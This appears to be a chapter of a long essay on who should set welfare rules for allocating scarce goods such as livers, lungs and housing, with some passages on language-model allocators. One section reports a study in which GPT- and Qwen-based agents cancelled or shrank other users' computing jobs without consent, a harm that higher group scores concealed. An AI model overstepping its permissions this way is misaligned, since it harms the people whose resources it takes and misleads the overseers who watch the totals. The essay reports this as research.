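Lin's argument still holds. A vendor who sells a housing allocator with a slider for γ can tell a rejected family that the housing office chose the setting. The office can reply that it used a setting the vendor offered. Both statements would be true, but nobody would have accepted responsibility for the result.

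A form of the prisoner's dilemma still arises, because doctors compete for organs on behalf of their patients. If several hospitals draw on one pool and can describe their patients as slightly sicker than they are, each helps its own patients by exaggerating. If all of them exaggerate equally, nobody moves up the list and the scores become less informative. Hospitals that exaggerate less would lose organs to the others.

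### Two ways to allocate a liver

The United Kingdom runs a central formula and operator choice side by side. The route a liver takes depends on how the donor died.

Livers donated after brain death go through the National Liver Offering Scheme. An algorithm calculates each patient's chance of being alive in five years with that liver and without a transplant. Some urgent groups have priority, and then the liver is offered to the patient in the country whose chance would rise most. According to the British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, the health service also considered ranking patients by need or by survival after the transplant, but it chose the gain from the transplant. The scheme is therefore close to a utilitarian rule that measures welfare by survival over five years.

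A liver donated after circulatory death, meaning the donor's heart had stopped, goes to the transplant centre whose zone the donor was in. *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a policy of NHSBT, the public body that runs organ donation, lets the centre accept the liver for any patient on its list. Under the same policy, all centres should work to the same allocation criteria "in the interests of equity and justice", which is hard to reconcile with that freedom. Centres have a clinical reason to use some local judgement, because these livers are about twice as likely to fail and a surgeon has to find a patient who can take the risk.

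The local route is growing. According to NHSBT's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation* (2025), surgeons transplanted 313 livers donated after circulatory death and 561 donated after brain death in 2024/25, so the local route supplied 36% of livers from deceased donors, up from 23% nine years earlier. NHSBT's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) lists 793 donors after circulatory death and 636 after brain death in 2025/26, though a much smaller share of livers donated after circulatory death is usable.

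Patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease that scars the bile ducts, have good reason to value this discretion. They are typically diagnosed in their twenties or thirties. PSC Support, a charity for these patients, said in 2025 that the way the national score weights age disadvantages them, and that the risk of death doesn't capture how ill they are. A 35-year-old woman who would probably survive five years with or without a transplant has little to gain under the score, even if she would spend those years exhausted without one and a transplant would give her decades of better health. The charity calls the centres' freedom to choose "a lifeline for some PSC patients", because doctors can use it to make up for the score's disadvantages.

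This brings real relief to people who might otherwise wait for years. But it corrects a fault in the welfare scale, which no operator's choice of γ would fix. PSC Support itself wants a score that includes quality of life, extra points for disadvantaged groups and an appeals process. It asks for local choice to continue until a revised scheme is shown not to unfairly disadvantage one group over another. That caution makes sense, since the health service had failed to make adjustments it had agreed to more than five years earlier. According to Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, the official review of the national scheme had finished by the end of 2025 and work was moving to implementation.

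The relief also depends on where a patient is registered. Another centre might judge the same woman less urgent than a man close to death, and that would be reasonable too. In 2024/25, people with her disease made up 10% of the adults who joined Birmingham's ordinary waiting list and 19% of those who got a transplant there. At King's College Hospital in London, they made up 14% and 9%. These percentages are based on few patients and combine both routes, and many of the patients transplanted had joined the list in earlier years. Doctors at the two centres could be using their discretion differently, but the figures don't establish that.

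### What the centres' figures reveal

The table uses NHSBT's figures for adults on the ordinary waiting list. The middle columns show how often each centre declined a liver that surgeons later transplanted into someone. The waiting times combine both routes.

| Centre | Declined, local route | Declined, national scheme | Median wait in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham | 22% | 48% | 228 |
| Cambridge | 27% | 60% | 72 |
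| King's College | 31% | 58% | 223 |
| Royal Free | 34% | 45% | 78 |
| Leeds | 49% | 56% | 137 |
| Edinburgh | 52% | 71% | 150 |
| Newcastle | 57% | 49% | 53 |

Centres clearly differ in the risks they accept. Donor age doesn't explain the difference, because centres' decline rates on the local route still ranged from 17% to 53% when the donor was 60 or younger. NHSBT's *Annual Report on Organ Utilisation* (2025) says this variation needs further evaluation, especially for livers donated after circulatory death.

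Newcastle declined the most livers on the local route and had the shortest wait, while Birmingham declined the fewest and had the longest, so the table doesn't support the idea that patients wait longer at more cautious centres. Newcastle's list is small, though, and NHSBT doesn't adjust the waits for how ill or how hard to match each centre's patients are. NHSBT also found no evidence that transplant rates in 2024/25 differed between English regions by more than chance. The figures therefore show unequal practice between centres, but not that patients in some regions are less likely to get a transplant.

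Regional differences can arise for reasons unrelated to anyone's welfare rule. Normothermic regional perfusion, which restores blood flow to the organs inside the donor's body, can make more livers usable after circulatory death. The British Liver Trust's *Potential for hundreds more liver transplants* reports that only about three of the ten organ retrieval centres use it regularly, though all ten should offer it by 2027. Anyone who attributes a difference between centres to their doctors' values would first have to rule out causes like this.

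The national scheme also leaves doctors some discretion. Counting only livers that surgeons eventually transplanted, doctors declined 56% of its offers. But a centre that declines a liver for the named patient can't give it to another patient of its choice, because the offer moves down the list. The power to refuse lets a surgeon protect her patient from an unsuitable organ, but gives her much less scope to favour one patient over another.

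An auditor could test whether the local route treats like patients alike by giving each centre the same anonymous list of patients and the same liver, then comparing their choices. This would separate the effect of a centre's rule from the effects of its organ supply and patient mix. Agreement would suggest that the doctors shared an unwritten rule.

### Settings that suit a target

An operator with no personal stake in who gets a scarce good may still want good performance figures. Suppose a hospital has one liver and two patients who need it, and its managers track the share of transplant patients who survive a year.

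| Patient | Survival with transplant | Survival without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Second | 85% | 30% | 55 points |

Choosing the first patient gives the hospital a survival rate of 95%, but 0.75 expected deaths between the two patients. Choosing the second lowers the survival rate to 85% and the expected deaths to 0.30. A hospital that wanted a high survival rate could therefore choose a rule that leads to more deaths, and describe it as making the best use of a scarce organ.

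Counting everyone who joins the list fixes the problem in this case. On that measure, one-year survival would be 62.5% if the first patient got the liver and 85% if the second did. NHSBT publishes both kinds of figure. For adults on the ordinary list, survival is 95% one year after a first transplant and 89% one year after joining the list.

Budgets can have a similar effect. A care service running out of money in March might lower γ because the worst-off applicants need the most expensive help. A housing office with a target for empty flats might favour applicants who can move tomorrow, which pushes people in hospitals and hostels down the list. Neither manager would need to lie, since people can defend a wide range of values for γ, usually including the convenient one.

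An auditor can look for settings that change just before a reporting deadline or when money runs short. A change is also suspicious if the recorded reason is about the office's performance and not the applicants. A single change might be innocent, but a setting that falls every March and rises every April needs an explanation.

### Changes that nobody records

An operator who controls the slider can change the rule temporarily. For example, a manager could raise γ from 1 to 4 on Monday, give a flat to a family she favours, and restore the old value on Tuesday. Anyone who inspected the settings after that would find γ at 1.

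Central schemes can also change without warning. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* describes an "unexpected and untested change" that came in with an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes on 11 September 2019. The change affected how many patients the algorithm listed as candidates for a liver, and NHSBT removed it on 19 September. The fault affected the scheme that serves the whole country, which supports the worry about a single formula. But NHSBT knew the dates, so its analysts could exclude that period from a later chart of how livers moved through the scheme.

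The review also gives dates for the deliberate changes. From 27 March to 9 July 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, NHSBT suspended offers to named patients and let centres choose among their clinically urgent patients. In May 2023 it stopped taking into account whether patients without cancer were in hospital. Outsiders can therefore see when the rule was different, including the period when NHSBT left the choice to operators.

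Local discretion can be harder to trace. When a doctor picks from her own list, there may be no setting to log, so the centre has to record whom it considered and why it made its choice. If an allocator has settings, an auditor can rerun a sample of past decisions at the declared values and look for any that come out differently. This would catch a manager who changed the settings without declaring it, provided the office had kept the applicants' data as it stood on the day of the decision.

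### Many operators and one pool

Operators who each act sensibly for their own side can still produce a poor result together. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this with AI agents, language models that act through software tools. In 77 simulated scenarios, several people made competing demands on one resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Either each person had a separate agent or one agent served them all. In all four settings, average group results were worse with separate agents.

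In the clinic, the calendar was full and each urgent patient needed an appointment by a set deadline. To fit one in, an agent had to rebook a routine patient. A run counted as a success for an urgent patient only if that patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. The table shows the average success rates for two of the models across all 24 clinic scenarios.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
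|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 84.3% | 74.2% |
| Separate agents | 70.5% | 65.3% |
| Separate agents with common instructions | 95.3% | 91.8% |

Lack of information explained only part of the problem. In 80% of the cases where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls and Opus 5's agents missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the relevant facts. The agents often booked the patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. The shared instructions told every agent not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers, and to make the booking before ending the call. Separate agents given these instructions did better than the coordinator.

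This supports a common rule more than a single decision-maker. Separate hospitals might keep their own staff and local knowledge and still follow the same procedure, at least if it covers the cases that matter. Written rules helped less when agents shared a food order or a booking. Instructions not to override other people or check out early improved the Claude agents' results but left them well below the coordinator's. A software check that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages was more effective. It rescued 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% when Paliskara and colleagues simply ran them again.

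The scores in these experiments measure group results, which can improve while individuals suffer. With the shared computing budget, agents built on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5's agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a manager who watched only the total would have missed the harm to those users. Another Claude model judged whether users had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones.

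Each agent in the clinic represented one patient, so the experiment is closer to hospitals competing for organs than to a housing office that ranks its own applicants. It also relied on someone who could give every agent the same instructions. NHSBT can do that for seven liver centres, but charities that share a supply of donated food and use allocators from different vendors may have nobody with that authority.

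## Leaving the rule to designers

If those charities all bought the same allocator, its designer would give them a common rule whether or not they had agreed on one. There is a good case for letting designers set the rule. They understand how an objective affects the ranking, including problems like a shifted zero point that few housing officers would notice. They can test a rule on thousands of past cases before anybody depends on it. The finished software also applies the same formula to a caseworker's friend as to a stranger.

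Britain's national liver allocation scheme shows that designers can set a welfare rule well, but also that they can set part of it without appearing to. NHS Blood and Transplant, which designed the scheme, sells nothing, so commercial motives don't explain its choices.

### How NHSBT chose the liver score

A working group began comparing ways to offer livers in November 2013. According to NHSBT's policy, the group's task was to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. The system that does best on one of these objectives may not do best on the other.

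The designers built one statistical model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how they tested the models in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Using patient records that had not been used to build the models, they simulated who would have received each liver if the scheme had ranked people by either model alone or by the difference between the two models' predictions. No single hospital could have run this comparison. Ranking by the difference gave the best results, judged by deaths on the list and years of life.

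The selected formula is the Transplant Benefit Score. A 2021 methods paper, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, defines it as the number of days a patient is expected to live over the next five years with a particular liver, minus the number expected over five years on the waiting list. Someone who would die today without the liver and would certainly live five years with it would score about 1,826. The score therefore measures time lived within the five years, not just the chance of being alive at the end of them.

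Suppose a woman of 30 and a man of 68 need the same liver. She would live 4 more years without a transplant and 34 with one. He would live 1 more year without it and 11 with it. The table shows how many years each gains if the score counts only years within a certain period from today.

| Period counted | Woman's gain | Man's gain | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 | 4 | Man |
| 10 years | 6 | 9 | Man |
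| 14 years | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| 20 years | 16 | 10 | Woman |
| Whole life | 30 | 10 | Woman |

She gains three times as much as he does over their whole lives, but the five-year score gives him four times as much as her. He would still rank higher if the window were ten years. A score that looks utilitarian can therefore favour whoever would die soonest, because a short window leaves out most of the benefit of a transplant to anyone who could survive for a few years without it.

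The designers had a practical reason for keeping the window short. Few patients are still waiting after two years, so there is little evidence about survival without a transplant even within five years, let alone fourteen. The short window also has a moral defence. The man will probably die if he doesn't get this liver, whereas the woman can wait for another, so she loses much less than 30 years if he gets this one. This is fair, but it assumes that her turn will come. As long as patients like him keep joining the list, her score won't exceed theirs until she has less than a year to live.

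### What the score does to younger patients

Researchers calculated the score for patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, using representative synthetic data for inputs missing from the records. The records covered 1,808 people ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, which usually requires a UKELD of at least 49. UKELD is a British measure of liver disease severity based on blood tests.

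| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Expected days without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Expected days with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older patients scored nearly twice as high although their disease was no more severe. Some could expect an offer with a UKELD below 49, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The researchers compared this with the American and Eurotransplant systems, which did not prioritise by age.

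Almost all of the difference comes from the estimate of survival without a transplant. Estimates of survival with a transplant varied less. Among the older patients, the middle half of these estimates spanned 65 days, compared with 329 days for survival without a transplant. The five-year cap helps to explain this, since a patient who would live 6 years after surgery and one who would live 40 both count as living 5. In practice, the score ranked these patients roughly by need, and it relied heavily on age to estimate need.

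That ranking is harder to defend because short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may distort the estimates. The estimate of a young patient's survival without a transplant also depends heavily on the later years, for which there is the least evidence.

The scheme's defenders can cite Allen and colleagues, who found that mortality on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, and that patients lived longer after joining the list than patients had before the scheme. Survival after transplantation didn't get worse. Mortality on the list also became more equal across age groups, because livers moved from younger patients to older ones. That is fairer if age shouldn't affect a patient's chance of dying on the list, but it may be less fair if the rule should give weight to the decades a young person stands to lose.

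Later results are less impressive. NHSBT's monitoring shows that 6% to 12% of adults on the ordinary list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining, depending on the year they joined, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so the scheme may have helped more than the worst figure suggests, but its advantage has not been constant.

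The claim about years of life is harder to check. NHS Blood and Transplant's public page, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, says NHSBT expected the scheme to increase the life-years gained from transplanted livers, but doesn't mention that the score stops counting after five years. The designers used life-years to compare formulas in their simulations, but two years of results can't show whether livers now add more years over patients' whole lives. A scheme could reduce deaths on the waiting list and still produce fewer life-years in total, as it would by choosing the man in the example.

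### Moral choices in the statistics

NHSBT published the formula, and PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme Introduced* told patients to expect a letter explaining that the new system would match livers "in a more in-depth way". But a patient could know the formula and still not know how it would rank her, because much of the ranking depends on how the designers estimated survival.

One such choice was the year of comparison. Survival on the waiting list had changed over time, so the original model included the year in which each patient joined. It then treated everyone who joined after 2012 as though they had joined in 2006, or in 2009 if they had cancer. When NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians re-examined this, they found that the choice of year changed the survival curve a great deal. They and the doctors they worked with agreed to use the most recent group of years instead,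 which is more sensible. But for several years, a setting that hardly anyone would recognise as a moral choice had affected who came first for a liver.

For the later part of the five years, the group had so little data that it agreed to use a simulated survival curve, based on other registries and what seemed clinically plausible. It also decided to drop any predictor that wasn't statistically significant. Even this rule left room for judgement. Seven months after the new estimates came into use, NHSBT dropped a predictor that had passed the statistical test, which was whether a patient without cancer was in hospital.

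The group that revised the score, six doctors from transplant centres and two NHSBT statisticians, ran 14 simulations with different data and settings. It judged them by deaths, total life-years and how often a patient with liver cancer came first, because there had been concern that these patients were getting few offers. That concern may have been a good reason to change the score, but acting on it involves a judgement about how to divide livers between groups of patients, and that judgement influenced a choice between statistical models.

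The scheme contains at least one quota, and no statistical model can show that its size is right. NHSBT keeps a separate "variant syndrome" list, which doesn't use the score, for patients the usual measures don't work for, such as those whose liver disease causes severe symptoms but little immediate risk of death. A random draw sends about one in ten of the livers that reach this stage to that list. Of 4,910 livers in NHSBT's figures, 491 went there and the rest went to the list ranked by benefit.

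None of these choices looks unreasonable, and someone had to make them, but the skills needed to make them aren't enough to settle the moral questions they raise. A statistician can say how uncertain the survival estimates become after two years, but that expertise doesn't determine whether a patient's thirtieth year after surgery should count as much as her third.

### The 2025 review of the liver scheme

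NHSBT has since reviewed the scheme. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the draft recommendations would base the new score on need and include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. The score would no longer use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients with certain diagnoses would get standard extra points, and the variant and cancer patients would join everyone else in a single system. Patients could appeal against their priority and use a public calculator to work out their scores.

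Moving from benefit to need might change the ranking less than the new treatment of age would, because expected survival after a transplant varied little in the Edinburgh records. The calculator could matter just as much, since it would let a 35-year-old see how her score would change if she were 65. In April 2025 patient charities had also asked NHSBT to have the calculation peer reviewed and to share it openly, according to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025).

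At the end of 2025, after the review was complete, Manas, NHSBT's medical director, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. The score has not changed yet, and the allocation policy in force since October 2025 still describes offers based on benefit. Earlier changes to the scheme stalled for years after everyone had agreed to them, so patients have reason to be cautious until they see dates for this one.

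The British Liver Trust explains that the recommendations went to NHSBT's own medical director and senior managers. Some of the specialists who helped to design or revise the score also co-wrote the favourable evaluation of it. This overlap is hard to avoid in a country with seven adult liver centres, and these specialists know the most about the subject. But it was researchers analysing the Edinburgh records who quantified the score's effect on younger patients, and outsiders can do that only if the designer publishes enough for them to rebuild the calculation.

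### Language models with a rule nobody wrote

NHSBT's designers could at least list their choices. The designer of an allocator built on a language model may not know what rule it follows, because the model's behaviour comes from training for other purposes as well as from any instructions the designer adds.

Shi and colleagues published a welfare benchmark in October 2025 to measure such behaviour. A language model handed out tasks one at a time to 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of very different ability. It did this for 63 sequences of 50 tasks each, taken from tests of mathematics and of questions that require several facts to answer. The researchers grouped the tasks so that the same recipients tended to do well throughout a sequence. The allocator could get more correct answers relative to cost by relying on the strongest recipients, or spread the work around and accept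 a lower return.

They scored each of the 20 models by multiplying its efficiency by its fairness, measured as one minus the Gini coefficient of the tasks received. They also scored some simple rules that need no language model.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the task to whoever has had the fewest | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Choose among the recipients with the best returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
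| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Choosing whoever had received the fewest tasks beat every model, and choosing at random beat 15 of the 20. Most models favored efficiency but were not very good at it. The most efficient model reached 69.46, little more than half of what the simple rule for returns achieved. The models gave up a lot of equality for a fairly small return. They may have been at a disadvantage, because they had only the last three rounds of history, while the simple rules used running totals.

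The ranking also depends on the score, which is a value judgement. Multiplying fairness by efficiency means that a 10% gain in one makes up for a loss of about 9% in the other. Nothing in economics requires that trade-off. If we take the square root of fairness before multiplying, so that inequality matters less, the rule for returns gets about 61 and the rule for equal shares gets about 38. This reverses the order of the top two, even though the allocators behave the same way as before.

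Even the order of averaging can change the ranking. Multiplying the published averages for Claude Sonnet 4 gives 33.8, ahead of DeepSeek's 32.0, but the leaderboard puts DeepSeek first and Claude fifth. This is probably because Shi and colleagues scored each sequence separately and then averaged the scores. The same choice arose for uncertain outcomes, where averaging before or after applying the rule could change the answer.

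A designer who used this score as an objective could also level down. If two equally capable recipients have 30 and 10 tasks and the allocator withholds 20 from the first, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.25 to 0. The return per unit of cost stays the same, so the score rises by a third even though one recipient has lost most of their work and the other has gained nothing. Average welfare times one minus the Gini coefficient passed the leveling-down test, but this score fails it because it replaces average welfare with a return on costs. The benchmark avoids the problem by requiring the allocator to hand out every task. A real system that could leave flats empty would need a different objective.

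### Small settings that change the rule

Shi and colleagues' experiments show that a designer can easily change a model's allocations by accident. When they limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of explanation, its fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45, and other models' scores also fell. A firm that shortened its allocator's answers to save money would therefore also change who receives the goods.

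Instructions also had large effects. The researchers tried four kinds of message on ten of the models. Threatening a penalty for high inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by about 6. Offering a reward for equal shares had a similar effect, while appeals to evidence or to fairness as a value had much smaller effects. Claude Sonnet 4 responded most strongly to the threat: its fairness rose from 0.49 to 0.72 and its efficiency fell from 69 to 51. One line in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a designer gives a model, can thus have the same effect as a change in γ, but without a number that anybody could inspect.

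The models also received a public ability rating for each recipient at the start. Those that ranked highest as general chatbots tended to keep relying on these ratings even when a recipient's results contradicted them. In a housing office, the equivalent would be an allocator that kept relying on a caseworker's first assessment after the applicant's situation had changed. A buyer can't avoid this by choosing a model with a high general ranking, since GPT-5-High was among the top general models and came last on the welfare leaderboard.

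These models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have replaced most of them. Newer experiments don't always show the same lean. The twelve models that Hosseini and colleagues tested in 2026 mostly chose at random when patients differed in their responsibility for their illness. In the shared-resource experiments, Claude Opus 5 never interfered with other users' jobs without consent. Neither experiment repeats the task game, so the 2025 scores are poor evidence about a current model. The finding that prompts and output limits can change an allocation is a better guide to what a buyer should test.

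### What models and people weigh in a kidney patient

The kidney experiments by Dickerson and colleagues help explain how a hidden rule can go unnoticed. A hospital that tested the models only on the simplest pairs of patients, who differed in age or drinking, would have found that the models mostly agreed with people, and might have concluded that they shared its patients' values.

The researchers then created eight patient profiles by combining two ages (30 and 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month and five a day) and two states of health (no other major problem, and skin cancer in remission). They paired each profile with every other one, making 28 pairs, and compared the models' choices with those of 289 people who had judged the same pairs in an earlier study. People generally gave age more weight than drinking. Many of the models gave drinking more weight, so they would choose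 a 70-year-old light drinker over a 30-year-old heavy drinker.

Some models decided by a single attribute. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People were more flexible and might choose the older patient when the younger one both drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Ranking attributes in a fixed order resembles leximin in form, because no advantage on a lower-ranked attribute can make up for a disadvantage on a higher-ranked one. But leximin gives absolute priority to the worst off, and it is hard to think of a theory that would justify giving that priority to the lighter drinker.

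In harder cases, on which people disagreed, models gave more weight than people did to expected years gained and to how many hours a patient would work after the transplant. People gave more weight to time spent waiting. A hospital in Norway that installed a model could therefore favour patients for their work, which the parliamentary majority opposed, even if no one had told the model to consider employment.

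Models were also more consistent than people. Across 14 pairs of patients, each put to every model 60 times, minority answers made up 0.2% to 6% of the total, depending on the model, compared with 17% among people. Dickerson and colleagues worry that this consistency hides reasonable disagreement, and it does. Consistency is also desirable in an allocator, since two identical patients shouldn't get different answers, but it becomes dangerous when the answers follow a rule that nobody approved.

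A designer can change the rule by training a model further on human choices. In one study, researchers did this with 3,960 decisions, 30 from each of 132 people. One model, Qwen-3-14B, correctly predicted 58% of people's other choices before the training and 77% after it. A decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that anyone can read, reached 78% on the same data. A designer needs a good reason to use a model whose rule nobody can read if a decision tree predicts people's choices as well.

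Training on human choices also leaves open whose choices to use. The people in these comparisons had no specified medical training, as Dickerson and colleagues' university points out, and no authority to allocate kidneys. Agreement with them shows that a model matches the choices of one group of respondents, but it doesn't make the rule legitimate.

### How to find an undocumented rule

An auditor can uncover much of a hidden rule without seeing the code. She starts with two identical applicants and checks that swapping their order on the page makes no difference. Then she changes one attribute at a time. If applicants who differ only in age get different priority, age matters, directly or through something the system infers from it. She should also test attributes that ought to have no effect, such as a name or a postcode.

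If the allocator reports a score, she can read off the size of each effect. If it reports only a choice, she can change one attribute to learn the direction of its effect but not its weight, which is why the simplest kidney cases were reassuring. To find the weight, she has to compare applicants who each have an advantage on a different attribute. For example, one housing applicant may have an extra child while the other has waited longer. If the first wins when the difference in waiting is five months and loses when it is seven, the allocator treats an extra child as worth about six months of waiting. The Edinburgh figures on age work the same way, with UKELD points in place of months.

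With many pairs, she can estimate all the weights together. A common method assumes that, if p is the chance that the allocator chooses A over B,

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₁ × (difference in children) + b₂ × (difference in months waited) + …

The ratio b₁/b₂ is then the number of months that one child is worth. This works best when the allocator sometimes gives different answers to similar cases. If it always follows a strict order, as the DeepSeek models did with age, no finite set of weights will fit properly, and the auditor should report the order instead.

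She can estimate γ in a similar way if the allocator uses figures for welfare. She can have it choose between a small gain for a person at 10 and a small gain for a person at 40. Under the Atkinson rule, a gain to the first person counts 4^γ times as much as an equal gain to the second. If the allocator switches to the second person only when their gain is 8 times as large, then 4^γ = 8 and γ is 1.5. In a second test, with people at 20 and 40, it should then switch when the second person's gain is about 2.8 times as large. If it switches at 4 times instead, the results fit the Kolm–Pollak rule, and quoting a value of γ would be misleading. If the allocator never switches, however large the second person's gain, it is behaving like maximin.

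For a language model, the auditor has to test the system exactly as the office will run it, with the same instructions and the same limit on answer length, and again after every update. She also needs to repeat each case, because a model that chooses the same patient 60 times out of 60 could still choose the other one about 5% of the time. In a city that makes ten thousand decisions a year, that would affect hundreds of people.

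An auditor who compares paired cases learns only the effects of what she thinks to change. Varying age in the liver score would show her that the score favours older patients, but not that it leaves out everything after five years. To find that, she would have to compare two otherwise identical patients who are sure to survive the first five years after a transplant, one who then lives one more year and one who lives thirty, and notice that their scores are the same.

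## Leaving the rule to regulators

An auditor who finds a gap like that can publish the finding but can't make the designer close the gap. A regulator can, because it has public authority to set binding rules. If the regulator answers to politicians whom voters can remove, people who lose under its rule also have a way to change the rule.

Under a single national rule, Cleo's chance of getting a home wouldn't depend on which town's manager handled her case, and hospitals that share a pool couldn't each choose the rule that suited their own patients. Public bodies also usually have to publish their rules and hear complaints, which a software vendor may never do.

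Regulators don't compete for organs or sell software, but they do worry about lawsuits and bad publicity. They also often know an allocator only through a few summary statistics.

### Lungs that skipped the list

Since March 2023, the United States has ranked lung candidates by a score out of 100. The weights are set by the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), whose board makes the country's allocation policy under the oversight of the federal Health Resources and Services Administration. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the original weights. Candidates could get up to 25 points for being unlikely to survive a year on the waiting list and up to 25 for expected survival over the five years after a transplant. Up to 15 more were for having a blood type, antibodies or height that made suitable donors rare. "Patient access" was worth up to 25, with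 20 for being under 18 and 5 for having once donated an organ. The last 10 were for placement efficiency, which mostly meant being near the donor.

The score seems to have worked well for patients. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the early evidence, reports more transplants, fewer deaths on the waiting list and no loss of short-term survival after transplant. But lungs travelled further, and organ procurement organisations, the local bodies that recover organs and offer them to hospitals, placed more of them with someone other than the next patient on the list. OPTN calls this allocation out of sequence. An HRSA representative told OPTN's lung committee that the practice affected one in five organs of all kinds in a year, and about 90% of patients on the waiting list.

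Offering a lung to patients in list order can take hours. In minutes from OPTN (2025), a committee member explained that each hospital has an hour to answer the first notification and then half an hour for each patient whose turn comes, so getting through 20 patients could take 11 hours. A coordinator facing a list like that may go straight to a hospital that is likely to accept. This sometimes saves a lung that would otherwise be wasted, and another member thought some out-of-sequence placement was necessary for that reason. But about 15% of lungs went out of sequence in 2024, so the published weights did not determine who got them.

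### The committee and the board

In October 2025 HRSA linked the rise in out-of-sequence placement to the new score, and the board asked the lung committee for a remedy. The obvious candidate was to give placement efficiency more weight, which would put fewer distant hospitals near the top of each list. The committee reviewed preliminary simulations on 30 October, eight days before its recommendations were due (OPTN, 2025). In mid-November the board asked for a full policy proposal by the 20th (minutes, OPTN, 2025).

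The committee compared three new scales for turning distance into points. The first cut the points to 50% for hospitals between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles away, and the second cut them to 25%. The third did the same as the second but gave full points to every hospital within 100 miles. Each shortened the typical journey by about 100 nautical miles.

| Scale | Weight on efficiency | Hospitals in the first 25 places (median, now 16) | Simulated deaths on the waiting list |
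|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 14 | Stable |
| Second | 15% | 14 | Slightly higher, within the margin of error |
| Third | 10% | 15 | Starting to rise |

Short candidates, who already get fewer transplants, might lose a little more under all three scales, and so might children. A representative of the scientific registry that analyses American transplant data pointed out that short candidates are disproportionately women, and that the disadvantages of being short and having blood type O compound each other. The registry also warned that the change might increase out-of-sequence placement, because hospitals would try to make up for the reduced access of their short and type O patients.

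On 17 November twelve committee members voted to leave the score unchanged while they monitored the trend, and nobody voted for any of the three scales. Out-of-sequence placement was already falling. The committee had also spent more than a year on other ways to speed up offers, which the board had approved but nobody had yet put into practice. The vice chair then asked which scale members would choose if they had to. Nine chose the second, at 15%, and three abstained.

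Three days later the board voted 30 to 2 for an emergency increase to 15%, with every other weight cut in proportion. Out-of-sequence placement of lungs was approaching its level from before the new score, according to the meeting summary (OPTN, 2025). But board members doubted that the improvement would last once people stopped watching, and they wanted to restart work on similar scores for other organs. HRSA also wanted urgent action. Its representative had told the committee that OPTN now faced legal liability, that growing legal costs were taking money away from patients, and that the government found this intolerable.

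The board had a real problem to solve, because a patient who has waited her turn has a serious complaint if a coordinator skips her for convenience, and a published list does little good if people ignore it. It is much less clear that the board should have changed the weights. If procurement organisations skip patients mainly to place lungs nearby, giving nearby patients more points will reduce violations by permitting what used to be a violation. The compliance figures would improve even if the same patients got the same lungs. One committee member, however, doubted that the data showed that organisations skip patients for this reason. Stricter enforcement, or the faster offers the committee had already designed, would have dealt with the skipping without changing which patients had priority. OPTN says that the new weights won't fully solve the problem.

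### What five points can do

An increase from 10% to 15% seems small. In a hypothetical case, candidates A and B each receive a share of the maximum for each part of the score. A is more likely to die waiting and is harder to match, while B's hospital is closer to the donor.

| Part of the score | A's share | B's share | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 0.6 | 0.4 | 25 | 23.61 |
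| Post-transplant survival | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biology | 0.3 | 0.2 | 15 | 14.17 |
| Patient access | 0 | 0 | 25 | 23.61 |
| Placement efficiency | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10 | 15 |

Under the old weights, A leads by 34.0 to 33.5. Under the new ones, B leads by 36.1 to 33.2, although neither patient's health nor address has changed. The two would tie at an efficiency weight of about 10.7%, so the board went well past the point where they change places. (The example keeps the shares fixed. In practice the new distance scale would alter them too.)

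The result depends on the relative weights of the parts. Efficiency now counts for 59% more relative to every other part of the score. B's advantage of 0.6 on efficiency used to make up for a disadvantage of 0.24 on waiting-list survival, and now makes up for one of 0.38.

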